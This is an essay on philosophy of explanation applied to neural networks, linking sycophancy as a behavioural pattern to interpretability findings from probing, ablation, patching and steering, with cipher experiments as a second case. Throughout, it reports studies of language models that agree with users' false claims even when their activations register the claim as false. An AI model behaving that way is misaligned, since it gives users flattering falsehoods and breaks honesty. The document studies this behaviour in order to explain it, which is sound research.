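# Linking pattern-level explanations of neural network behaviour to mechanistic accounts

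## An output, the pattern it fits, and the network that produced it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted by a training procedure, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. People tend to explain why a network produced a particular output in one of two ways. They point to a regularity in the network's behaviour that the output fits, or they describe the computation inside the network that produced it. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that attempts the second. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) define the field by its aim of explaining behaviour through causal mechanisms. They warn against treating the study of behaviour as a rival, since hypotheses about the inside of a network draw on what the network does. It is less clear whether the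 two kinds of answer combine into a single explanation of a single output.

Suppose a user wrongly says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a language model agrees. A common explanation is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, follow earlier work in separating sycophantic praise, which is unwarranted flattery, from sycophantic agreement, in which a model changes an otherwise correct answer to match the user's position. The Sydney reply is sycophantic agreement only if the model would have correctly named Canberra had the user offered no opinion. If it would have named Sydney anyway, the reply is an ordinary factual error. Sycophancy is a behavioural pattern, meaning a regularity in a network's outputs across many inputs, described without reference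 to the network's internals.

The other explanation describes what happened inside the network. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, opens with the same example and gives two accounts of it. The first, "blind agreement", is that nothing in the model distinguishes the user's false belief from a true one. The second is that the parts of the network that respond to false statements also respond to this one, but later parts produce agreement anyway. Both accounts lead to the same reply, so we can't tell from the reply which is right. Pandey argues for the second, based on experiments on twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Pandey uses "know" in the title to mean only that the activations carry a signal separating true statements from false ones, and claims nothing about awareness or intent.

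There are other kinds of explanation. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, sorts the explanations now in use along four axes: level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. Its taxonomy includes accounts of a model's internals, accounts of how training unfolded, and statistical learning theory.

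### What a language model computes

A language model takes in text and returns probabilities for what comes next. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) show how one common tokeniser splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. The model replaces each identifier with a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training. From then on it works only with vectors, one for each position in the text.

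The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its result to the vector it receives. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the arithmetic, leaving aside some rescaling steps. If x is the vector at one position as it enters a layer, and the attention block adds a, then the feed-forward block computes its contribution f from x + a, and the vector that leaves the layer is x + a + f. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because the blocks only add, the final vector is a sum of contributions, and one can ask how much each part of the network pushed the output towards a given word.

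An attention block consists of several parallel attention heads, which move information between positions. To update a position, a head computes a weight αⱼ for that position and each earlier position j. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The head then adds the sum of αⱼ · xⱼW over those positions, where W is a fixed matrix specific to the head. The weights determine where the information comes from, and W determines what the head passes on. In the Sydney exchange, attention is how the user's claim, several tokens back, can affect the first word of the reply. The feed-forward block handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to get a list of neuron values, and multiplies those by a second matrix.

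After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. Other software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore separates a language model, which returns a probability distribution over next tokens, from the system around it, which produces a finished text. Strictly, "the model agreed" describes the system. Experimenters often avoid this problem by making the answer a single token. Chen and colleagues, for example, end their prompts with the start of a reply, "I believe the answer is (", so that the next token is the letter of one of four options.

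A network's weights are the entries in its matrices. Training sets them, first by having the model predict the next token in a large amount of text and then, in most chat models, by further rounds that favour the responses human raters prefer. Activations are the numbers that a part of the network computes on a given input, so they differ between a prompt that mentions Sydney and one that mentions Canberra. The weights stay the same between conversations and nothing else in the model carries over, so a lasting tendency of the model must have its basis in the weights. A single output depends on both the weights and the activations produced by that prompt.

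Anyone with the model can inspect all of these numbers, but by themselves they explain very little. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that one could write the whole network as an enormous composite function and still have no explanation of what it does in a specific context.

### Six ways of looking inside

Probing trains a separate, simple classifier to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. Keller and Eisenmann describe a case close to the Sydney one. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) recorded activations while a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B, processed true and false statements, and a classifier using the activations from layer 12 told the two apart with 94% accuracy. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare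 the situation to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond would still not represent the word in any meaningful sense.

Researchers find out what a network uses by intervening, which means deliberately changing an input or an internal activation and seeing what else changes. The simplest intervention is ablation, which disables a component, for instance by setting its output to zero. When Pandey ablated a small set of attention heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the rate of sycophantic agreement rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging factual statements barely changed (69% to 70%). When Chen and colleagues ablated a small set of heads in another model, sycophancy fell. These results are probably compatible, because the two searches looked for different kinds of heads. Pandey looked for heads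 that respond differently to wrong and right opinions, which Chen and colleagues suspect reflect truthfulness. Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without an opinion, and so found heads that carry what the user said. Removing a signal that the user is wrong should raise agreement, while removing the user's opinion should lower it. Ablation can also miss a component's role, since other parts of the network can make up for the loss. In Pandey's experiments, replacing the heads' output with an average had a clear effect in a model with 7 billion weights but did not show one at 70 billion.

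Activation patching replaces an activation instead of removing it, as ablation does. In Millière and Buckner's example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is", stores its activations, and then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" with one component's activation swapped for the stored one. If the answer moves from Berlin towards Paris, that component carries information that affects the answer. Repeating this over many components is one way to search for a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a task.

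Chen and colleagues patched activations from a plain question into the same question with a wrong user opinion attached. Let D be the logit of the originally correct answer minus the logit of the answer the user named, with D₀ its value on the plain question, D₁ its value with the opinion added, and D₂ its value after the patch. Their measure is (D₂ − D₁) / (D₀ − D₁), which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the plain result. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the residual stream at the last position began to help at about layer 12. In a control with no user opinion, where only the letters of two options were swapped, the patch did almost nothing before layer 17. They take this gap as evidence that the user's opinion reaches the last position several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

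Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. Researchers commonly compute the vector by averaging the activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. Pandey built a "sycophancy direction" this way from 200 pairs of prompts, with the user's opinion wrong in one prompt and right in the other. Removing that direction from the residual stream of Gemma-2-27B, instead of adding it, raised sycophantic agreement from 10.5% to 100%. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes that steering depends on the quality of the vector and that it is uncertain how far its effects generalise. Any such edit, if large enough, may also put the network in a state it never reaches on ordinary text. Millière and Buckner therefore ask that the change in behaviour fit the hypothesis being tested and not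 come merely from disturbing the network.

Sparse autoencoders address the problem that individual neurons rarely represent just one thing. A feature is a property of the input or task that a network encodes, often as a direction in the space of its activations. (Many researchers also use the word for the direction itself, a confusion that Williams and colleagues discuss.) Networks appear to encode more features than they have neurons by giving the features slightly overlapping directions, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network trained to rebuild an activation vector as a sum a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …, where the f's are a long list of learned directions and only a few of the a's are nonzero for any given input. Researchers choose in advance which property a probe should detect, but they interpret a sparse autoencoder's directions only after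 training. Pandey compared the top 100 of these directions for sycophancy with the top 100 for false factual statements, and at one layer of Gemma-2-2B found 24 in both lists, about 39 times the number expected by chance. The rebuilt vector never quite matches the original, so the learned directions may miss some of what the network computed.

Attribution graphs show how such features feed into one another on the way to an output. To build them, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace parts of a model with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them, then trace the features in this "replacement model". Keller and Eisenmann describe the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph has one step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. Researchers have to group and label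 the features by hand, and on some prompts too few features are interpretable for the method to work. The graph also describes the replacement model, so it is evidence about the original only to the extent that the two work the same way internally.

### One output and a general tendency

"Why did the model agree about Sydney?" and "Why does the model tend to agree with users?" are different questions, and the methods do not all address the same one. An attribution graph is specific to one prompt. The patching results of Chen and colleagues summarise many questions, but these were selected. The researchers started with 2,476 multiple-choice questions and kept those that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong once the user had stated a wrong opinion, after further checks that it was following the content of the options and not their letters. The results describe how agreement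 happens when it does, not why a user's opinion changes the model's answer to one question and not another.

The strength of the tendency also matters. Before any ablation, Gemma-2-2B went along with the user in 28% of Pandey's cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 39%. Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta made by repeating the later stages of training on the same base model as Llama-3.1-70B, did so in only 3.5%. "It tends to agree with users" therefore means something different for each model. How much a pattern explains when it holds only some of the time is a problem for any theory of subsumption, the kind of explanation that shows a case to be an instance of a general pattern or law.

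Inferring a general tendency from a single case is risky. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that insight into a whole system cannot usually be extrapolated from methods tailored to specific contexts. Inferring a single case from a general tendency is no safer, because a head that carries the user's opinion on most prompts may have done little on the Sydney prompt, and only an experiment on that prompt could show whether it did. It is also uncertain whether "sycophancy" names one thing. When the user only asked "Are you sure?" and proposed no answer, Chen and colleagues found that just 4 of the 10 most influential early heads were the same as before. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, report three modes of sycophancy that look much alike in the text but separate cleanly in the activations.

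### Three claims

With the two questions apart, the proposal that a pattern and a mechanism jointly explain an output comes to three claims.

1. The pattern explains the output. The model agreed that Sydney is the capital of Australia because it tends to agree with what users assert. This is the upper link.
2. The mechanism explains the pattern. The model tends to agree with what users assert because certain parts of the network, through their activities and the way they are organised, produce that agreement across many prompts. This is the lower link.
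3. The mechanism therefore explains the output through the pattern. Those parts of the network account for the reply about Sydney by accounting for the tendency of which the reply is an instance. The two links taken together are the explanatory chain.

The upper link fails if the model would have named Sydney without any prompting, however good the account of its sycophancy is. The lower link fails if the parts researchers have found accompany agreement but do not produce it. A mechanism must consist of parts whose activities and organisation together produce the behaviour, so finding a direction that a probe can detect is not enough to establish one.

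The third claim is harder to test because a rival explanation doesn't need the pattern. Someone could patch the network on the Sydney prompt itself, find which heads moved the user's claim to the last position, and explain the output directly from the mechanism, without referring to sycophancy. Anyone who defends the chain has to say what the pattern adds to that explanation.

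## Explaining an output by the pattern it falls under

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about whether showing that an event fits a generalisation is enough to explain it. The upper link depends on the answer. If it is enough, then "the model tends to agree with users" explains the Sydney reply provided the tendency is real and the reply fits it; otherwise, the explanation must meet some further condition.

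### Covering laws

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave the idea its classic form in 1948. They took an explanation to be an argument whose premises are general laws and statements of the particular circumstances, and whose conclusion describes the event. The conclusion must follow deductively from the premises, the laws must be necessary for deriving it, and every premise must be true. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) gives the example of a steel bearing that moves across a flat table. It moves because magnetic fields attract ferrous metals (the law) and someone has brought a magnet close (the circumstance).

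For the Sydney reply the argument would run as follows.

1. Law: whenever a user states an opinion on a factual question, the model agrees.
2. Circumstance: a user stated that Sydney is the capital of Australia.
3. Conclusion: the model agreed that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

The conclusion follows, but the law is false because Gemma-2-2B, for one, agreed in only 28% of Pandey's cases. Hempel later added a statistical schema for such cases. Its laws have the form p(P|Q) = r, meaning that the probability of P given Q is r, and the premises support the conclusion to degree r without guaranteeing it. Páez points out in *Axe the X in XAI* that Hempel required r to be very high, so that someone who knew the premises would have expected the event. A rate of 28% is far too low. Llama-3.3-70B hardly ever agreed, so on this schema its record explains why it usually does not agree, but not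 why it occasionally does.

One could raise r by describing the circumstances more narrowly. If a model gave in to users more often on capitals that people commonly get wrong, a law about those questions would make the Sydney reply more probable. But each added condition makes the law cover less, and at the limit it covers one prompt and only restates what happened there. Hempel also wanted laws to be general in form, with no mention of particular things, and "Gemma-2-2B tends to agree with users" mentions a particular model. The wider law "Chat models tend to agree with users" comes closer to this, but it groups together models that agree at very different rates.

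Erasmus and colleagues state the statistical requirement more loosely, as a higher probability of the event. Their example is a patient with breast cancer who carries a mutation in the gene *BRCA1*, which makes the disease more likely. If "higher" means higher than it would otherwise have been, an explanation by sycophancy easily meets the requirement. A model that nearly always names Canberra when asked plainly has almost no chance of naming Sydney, so even a 28% chance after the user's remark is a large increase. This requirement differs from Hempel's because it depends on the comparison with the plain question rather than on the size of r.

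The comparison also deals with a well-known counterexample. All hexed salt dissolves in water, and this hexed salt was put in water, so it dissolved. The argument is valid and its premises are true, but the hex had nothing to do with the result. Erasmus and colleagues hold that adding the hex to an explanation of why salt dissolves makes it a worse explanation, but still an explanation. That standard is too lenient for the upper link. If the model would have named Sydney without the user's remark, the remark was as irrelevant as the hex, even if the model does tend to agree with users.

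### Unification

Páez remarks that philosophers now regard Hempel's two schemas as of only historical interest. But the idea that generality explains has survived. Michael Friedman proposed in 1974 that science explains by reducing the number of facts we have to accept without explanation. Philip Kitcher pointed out formal problems with Friedman's version and then offered his own, which Prasetya sets out in detail in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*.

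Kitcher counts forms of argument, which he calls argument patterns. An argument pattern consists of a sequence of schematic sentences, a set of filling instructions, and a note of which sentences are premises and which follow from them. A schematic sentence has dummy letters in place of some of its words, as in "Organisms homozygous for A develop P". Filling instructions specify what may replace each letter. In this example, the name of an allele (a variant of a gene) replaces A. Newtonian mechanics supplies a few such patterns. The same laws yield the orbits of planets, the paths of projectiles and the tides when masses, positions and velocities are filled in.

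A set of argument patterns explains better if it yields more kinds of fact and needs fewer kinds of premise. The patterns must also be stringent, meaning that their filling instructions restrict which terms can fill the blanks. Without that condition, the syllogism would explain nearly everything, since any predicates and names can fill it.

Sycophancy can be written in this format: "The user asserts that A is the answer to Q. The model gives whatever answer the user asserts. So the model gives A as the answer to Q." The filling instructions are to replace Q with a factual question and A with the user's answer to it. From these three sentences one can derive the Sydney reply and any number of others. One can also measure this saving as compression.

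On this account, though, whether the derivation explains the reply depends on how its pattern compares with rival patterns over everything the model outputs, not on the Sydney prompt alone. A rival such as "The model gives the reply that human raters would have preferred" might yield agreement, flattery and politeness all at once. If its filling instructions were strict enough, it would displace sycophancy as the explanation. The derivation's conclusion must also be true, but when the three sentences are applied to Gemma-2-2B, they yield a false conclusion in 72% of Pandey's cases. They would need another premise that separates the questions on which the model gives way from those on which it doesn't.

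### Whether a network is explainable on these accounts

Erasmus and colleagues, Prasetya, and Páez have argued over whether these theories apply to neural networks. Their shared example is an image classifier that sorts mammograms into four grades of breast density. In testing, it matched expert assessments 77% of the time.

Erasmus and colleagues say that all the main theories of explanation apply to neural networks. They would explain one classification deductively, by deriving the grade from every weight in the network, its architecture, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable class. They use the statistical schema to explain the classifier's accuracy from its training procedure and data. Their argument relies on what they call the indefeasibility thesis, that making an explanation more complex does not make the phenomenon any less explainable.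 A list of millions of weights may give nobody any understanding, but they treat understanding as separate from explanation and dependent partly on the audience.

Prasetya accepts this for the theories that Erasmus and colleagues discuss but denies it for Kitcher's theory, under which complexity counts directly against an explanation. The weights of an 18-layer network form a huge set of premises, but the conclusions are only about breast tissue. He concludes that the useful question is in what sense a network is explainable.

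Páez rejects even the deductive version. Hempel refused to count "conveniently telescoped summaries of finite sets of data" as laws, and Páez thinks a description of a trained network is such a summary because it only conjoins particular facts about one artefact. He adds that nobody can verify the description, because the hidden layers are inaccessible and many different settings of the weights would fit the training data equally well. This second argument is weak for any model whose weights are public, since anyone can read which of the possible settings training produced. The first argument is harder to answer, although a network, unlike a summary of past data, returns outputs for images that nobody has yet taken.

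None of the three bears much on the kind of premise the upper link uses. A behavioural pattern is far shorter than a list of weights, so Prasetya's main objection doesn't apply to it. A language model produces text on nearly every subject, so we can't generalise to it from the mammogram classifier's narrow range. Prasetya also claims that AI systems in general don't use small sets of principles to produce their outputs. That may be true, but Kitcher's test is about what we can derive from a small set of principles, and a complicated process can produce results with simple regularities.

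### Cummins's objection

People readily accept explanations by pattern, which is one reason to distrust them. In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (2010), the psychologists Joseph Williams and Tania Lombrozo had volunteers learn to sort pictures of robots into two kinds. An obvious feature sorted most of the robots correctly, and a subtler one sorted them all. Volunteers who had to explain why each robot belonged to its kind found the subtler rule more often than volunteers who had to describe the robots. Looking for an explanation seems to push people towards patterns that cover every case. In *The Hazards of Explaining* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder found that when the available patterns had exceptions, explaining made people learn worse, because they overgeneralised. A pattern that holds in 28% of cases fails in most cases, so feeling that "sycophancy"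 explains a reply is poor evidence that it does.

The philosopher Robert Cummins went further in his 2000 paper, *"How Does It Work?" versus "What Are the Laws?"*, arguing that subsumption in psychology does not explain at all. His argument has four steps.

1. The laws that psychologists discover are effects, meaning regularities in how a particular kind of system behaves.
2. An effect is a thing that needs explaining.
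3. To place a case under an effect is only to say that the effect has occurred again.
4. So placing a case under an effect does not explain the case.

Cummins's best-known illustration is the McGurk effect, in which watching a speaker's lips form one consonant changes the consonant that people hear. If someone asks why a listener misheard a syllable, "because of the McGurk effect" only names what happened. The standard comparison is with Molière's medical student, who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. He thought that psychologists should explain a capacity by analysing it into simpler capacities and showing how they are organised. For a language model, that analysis would belong to the lower link.

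Páez makes a similar complaint about neural networks. Suppose a reliable cat detector correctly labels a picture of a cat. Explaining the label by citing the high probability that the detector labels cats correctly only repeats that it is reliable, which we already knew from testing it. Páez concludes that the statistic does not help explain how the detector reached this particular label.

Cummins's first step holds almost by definition for behavioural patterns such as sycophancy, which do need explaining. But something that needs explaining can still explain something else. Corrosion in a cable explains why a bridge fell, even though an engineer may go on to ask what caused the corrosion. The argument therefore depends on the claim that to cite an effect is only to report that it has occurred again. This claim is false of a pattern that also implies what the system would have done in other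 circumstances, though it is true of one that only lists its instances, which Hempel would not have called a law either.

### What the output depended on

Even explaining a patient's sleep by opium's "dormitive virtue" is slightly informative, because it attributes the sleep to the opium and so rules out that the patient was simply tired. Explaining a model's reply as "sycophancy" rules out more, since it excludes both an ordinary factual error and an unlikely token chosen by chance. It also implies that the reply depended on the user's opinion.

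How much this explains depends on the question. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, recall that people usually understand a why-question relative to a set of alternatives, which varies with the context and the asker's interests. The user's remark explains why the model said Sydney when it says Canberra if asked plainly, but not why it gave way here and held firm about the capital of Canada, since both exchanges contained such a remark. Páez's complaint is about how a network reached its output, which a behavioural pattern indeed does not show.

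*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for finding explanations of this kind. It defines an explanation as a claim about behaviour that one can test by editing the prompt, and it sets aside the internal computation. The system runs a model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, and a second model picks out unexpected behaviour. An automated investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour recurs.

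In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, to explain some animation code. The code contained a function that takes two numbers, named "max" and "min", and adds "min" to a random whole number from 0 to "max" minus 1. With a "max" of 10 and a "min" of 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range as 2 to 9. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 runs, and in 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the two numbers "a" and "b".

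That single edit shows that the output depended on the names, and it needs no general pattern. But it does not show which property of the names mattered, such as the exact words "max" and "min", their length, or their meaning. The investigator found that "upper" and "lower" also triggered the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. These results suggest that names implying a range mislead the model. This pattern adds to the single case by identifying the property of the input on which the output depended. A defender of the upper link can make the same argument about Sydney. One edited prompt shows that the user's remark mattered, but many prompts are needed to show that it mattered as an opinion rather than because it put the word "Sydney" into the text.

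Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the written explanations are probably partly wrong or miss important causes, and they themselves rely only on the measured effects of the edits. They also filter out unstable behaviour, such as a story whose heroine changes from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. Some outputs may not fit any pattern that anyone could state.

They then tested whether looking inside the network helps predict the effect of an edit. A language model read a transcript and predicted whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. Giving it any of three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders, did not make it more accurate. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but almost never a causal relation between them. For one tool, a judge found an explicit statement of such a relation for 0.6% of the edits that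 changed the behaviour. This is evidence against reading activations to find out what an output depended on. We can infer little from it about mechanistic explanation in general, because the experiment excluded patching and steering, the methods that test causes.

Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026), in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, start from counterfactual explanation, which cites facts whose absence would have changed the outcome. They argue that a definition of a good explanation must also take into account how far the listener already believes each fact cited. If they are right, Cummins's objection holds for some audiences and fails for others. A newcomer learns from "It tends to agree with users" that the user's remark made the difference. A researcher who chose the prompt to study sycophancy already knew that, so for that researcher, calling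 the output sycophantic only names a dormitive virtue.

### A test on ciphers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) report a pattern they had predicted before measuring it. They worked with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Rot-13, for example, shifts each letter by 13 places. Decoding is mechanical, so how ordinary the hidden sentence sounds should not matter. McCoy and colleagues expected it to affect language models' accuracy, because the models are trained mostly to predict likely text.

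McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to reason that the best output for a given input is the one that maximises P(input | output) × P(output), where P(output) is how probable the output is as a piece of text. For a cipher, only one sentence could have produced the coded input, so P(input | output) should be zero for every other sentence and P(output) should be irrelevant. But a network's estimates are never that exact. Suppose it estimates P(input | output) at 0.6 for the right sentence and 0.2 for a wrong one that is ten times as probable in English. The wrong sentence then scores higher, by a ratio of 2 to 0.6. McCoy and colleagues claim that a system under this training pressure should behave roughly as if it did this calculation, not that models actually carry it out.

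To test this, they took 100 sentences from a news service and made two progressively less probable versions of each. For the first, they swapped in unlikely but grammatical words of the same length, so that "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the second, they shuffled the words of the first. GPT-4, at the time OpenAI's leading model, decoded 51% of the original sentences from rot-13 and 13% of the shuffled ones.

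The pattern works well as a unifying explanation. McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found effects of probability in all of them. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% when it was improbable. The frequency of the task mattered too. GPT-4 decoded 82% of shift-cipher messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2, which is rare in internet text. A shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3, so difficulty can't explain the gap. Sorting provided a control. GPT-4 scored 80% at putting words into alphabetical order but 32% at putting them into reverse order, which text mentions about 150 times less often. For numbers, where ascending and descending order are about equally common, it scored 82% and 80%. The pattern fits less well with rot-13, which is by far the most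 common shift in the text they sampled, because GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of documents.

Cummins could still call all this a set of effects. McCoy and colleagues explain the effects through the training task but give no mechanism, so their account does not supply the lower link. For the upper link, they claim that improbable answers are harder for a model than probable ones. This is a claim about rates, so applying it to a single failure takes some arithmetic.

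GPT-4 failed on 87% of the jumbled sentences, so Hempel's statistical schema would explain any one of those failures fairly well. But GPT-4 also failed on 49% of the ordinary sentences. If the two sets were otherwise equally hard, and improbability never helps, then 49 of every 87 failures on jumbled sentences would have happened anyway, and only 38, or 44%, were due to improbability. In the Sydney case, where a model reliably gives the right answer to a plain question, nearly every agreement with a wrong opinion is due to the opinion, even if the model agrees only 28% of the time. High probability is therefore a poor guide to whether a pattern explains one of its instances. A better guide is the difference from what would have happened otherwise. This difference is easier to establish for Sydney, because an experimenter can delete the user's opinion and ask the question again, whereas nobody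 can make the answer to a cipher more probable without changing the answer.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same group (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. They report that its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, and that it used more hidden reasoning tokens on the improbable ones. But on the original tests it did about as well on rare tasks as on common ones, and a gap reappeared only when the researchers made the sorting and cipher tasks harder. On acronyms, it scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one, but used far more tokens on the rare one.

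These figures describe a system from September 2024, and models have improved a great deal since, but they still show how a pattern can explain a larger share of a model's individual failures as the model gets better. By the same arithmetic and assumptions as before, the system fails in 53 of every 100 of the least probable cases, and 8 of those failures would have happened anyway. Improbability then accounts for the other 45, or 85% of the failures, compared with 44% for GPT-4.

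## When a behavioural pattern is more than a label

Anyone can invent a name for a set of outputs and then cite the name to explain one of them. Calling the Sydney reply sycophantic explains more than this only if the model's outputs contain a regularity that the word describes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for such regularities while defending the view that beliefs are patterns in what people do. He developed the test using grids of dots, but it applies to any data.

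### Shorter than a list

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) shows six frames, each made of 900 black and white dots. One program made all six by drawing the same five black bars and adding a different amount of random noise to each frame. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. When there is little noise, a shorter message can describe the bars and list the dots that deviate from them. The noisiest frame has so many exceptions that this saves nothing. Dennett holds that a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

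Mere labels fail this test. Naming the frames A to F and sending a single letter seems to take far fewer than 900 bits, but Dennett points out that a general system would need a name for every possible frame, and the longest names would then take 900 bits.

The same arithmetic works for a model's outputs. Suppose a model has answered 1,000 yes/no questions, half of them with yes. Listing the answers takes 1,000 bits. Now suppose that a rule predicts each answer from the question, that the rule takes 100 bits to write down, and that it errs at a rate e. If the errors follow no order, marking them takes about 1,000 × H(e) bits, where

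H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

At an error rate of 5%, the exceptions take about 286 bits. The rule itself takes another 100, for a total of about 386, so the rule compresses the data. At 40%, the exceptions take about 971 bits and the total is about 1,071, which is longer than the plain list. The break-even error rate is about 32%.

That threshold depends on the amount of data, because we write the rule down only once. For 10,000 answers, the 40% rule takes about 9,710 + 100 = 9,810 bits, against 10,000 for the list, so it passes. The formula also gives the same value for e and 1 − e, because anyone can reverse a rule that is usually wrong. "Gemma-2-2B agrees with the user" is false in 72% of Pandey's cases and "Gemma-2-2B holds firm" in the other 28%, but both compress the record of agreements and refusals equally well, so compression alone doesn't settle which of them to call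 the pattern.

Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, uses the term total description length for the length of a model plus the length of the data given that model. He illustrates it with the string 0110111001101110. Writing "01" eight times takes 2 bits and gets ten positions wrong. Writing "01101111" twice takes 8 bits and gets two wrong. For simplicity, he counts one bit per error, so the totals are 12 and 10, against 16 for copying the string. Recording where the errors fall would take about 13 bits for the ten and 7 for the two, bringing both totals to about 15 and removing nearly all the difference between them. The string is also exactly "01101110" written twice, an 8-bit rule with no errors that is not among his candidates. No procedure can find the shortest description of every string, so a failure to compress a neural network's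 outputs does not prove that they have no pattern.

### What compression leaves out

A rule can compress every recorded output and still fail to predict the next one. Nelson Goodman made this problem famous in the 1950s with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but if all emeralds are green, those first examined after that date will be green, and if all emeralds are grue, they will be blue. Goodman called a predicate projectible if its observed instances give reason to expect it in new cases, as those of "green" do and those of "grue" do not.

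The same ambiguity arises without invented words when networks are trained to turn statements into questions. "The dog can swim" becomes "Can the dog swim?" whether the rule is to move the first auxiliary verb or to move the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules produce different questions from "The dog that can swim will eat", where moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Can the dog that swim will eat?" Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, recount that McCoy and colleagues found in 2018 that recurrent networks, an older design, learned a rule based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues later used the same training data with a different training objective, and their models learned the rule based on clauses. The training examples therefore did not determine which pattern a network would follow on new sentences.

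Sycophancy also has competing descriptions of this kind. In a multiple-choice test, "the model picks the letter that the user named" and "the model adopts the user's opinion" may compress the same outputs equally well. They make different predictions for a prompt in which the user gives an opinion without naming a letter. An explanation of the Sydney reply needs the second rule, because it implies something about how the model would have responded to differently worded remarks. This is why Chen and colleagues checked for letter-following.

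The length of a description also depends on the vocabulary. A language with a short word for grue and none for green would make grue the simpler hypothesis. Mathematicians have partly answered this problem by showing that changing from one general-purpose programming language to another alters the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translation program. That amount hardly matters for very large data sets, but for a few hundred prompts it can exceed the length a rule saves. In *Really Real Patterns*, Millhouse looks instead at how simple an interpretation someone needs to find the pattern in the data. Goodman favoured predicates with a long record of successful use in prediction. "Sycophantic" has such a record for courtiers and employees, but that is at best weak evidence that it will help predict what language models do.

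Dennett accepts that patterns depend partly on the observer. His bars are obvious to the eye, but they would disappear if someone wrote the same dots as hexadecimal digits, because the groups of four would not line up with the bars. He also imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors. Brown has found further order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works harder for each prediction. Both do better than chance and get rich, and Dennett sees no need to call either pattern an illusion.

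A developer who wants to know roughly how often a model will give way to users is in Jones's position, but someone who wants to know why it gave way about Sydney and held firm about the capital of Canada needs a pattern like Brown's.

### What counts as an instance

The philosopher John Haugeland, who criticised Dennett's account in "Pattern and Being", thought that recognising a pattern requires standards. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains his view through chess. Someone who knows the standards that constitute the game can recognise pieces as rooks and pawns. A rook-shaped piece of wood is a rook only if it has a place in a game with rules. In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) remarks that Haugeland sees him as contributing to ontology, the study of what exists, but describes himself as shy of ultimate conclusions on such matters.

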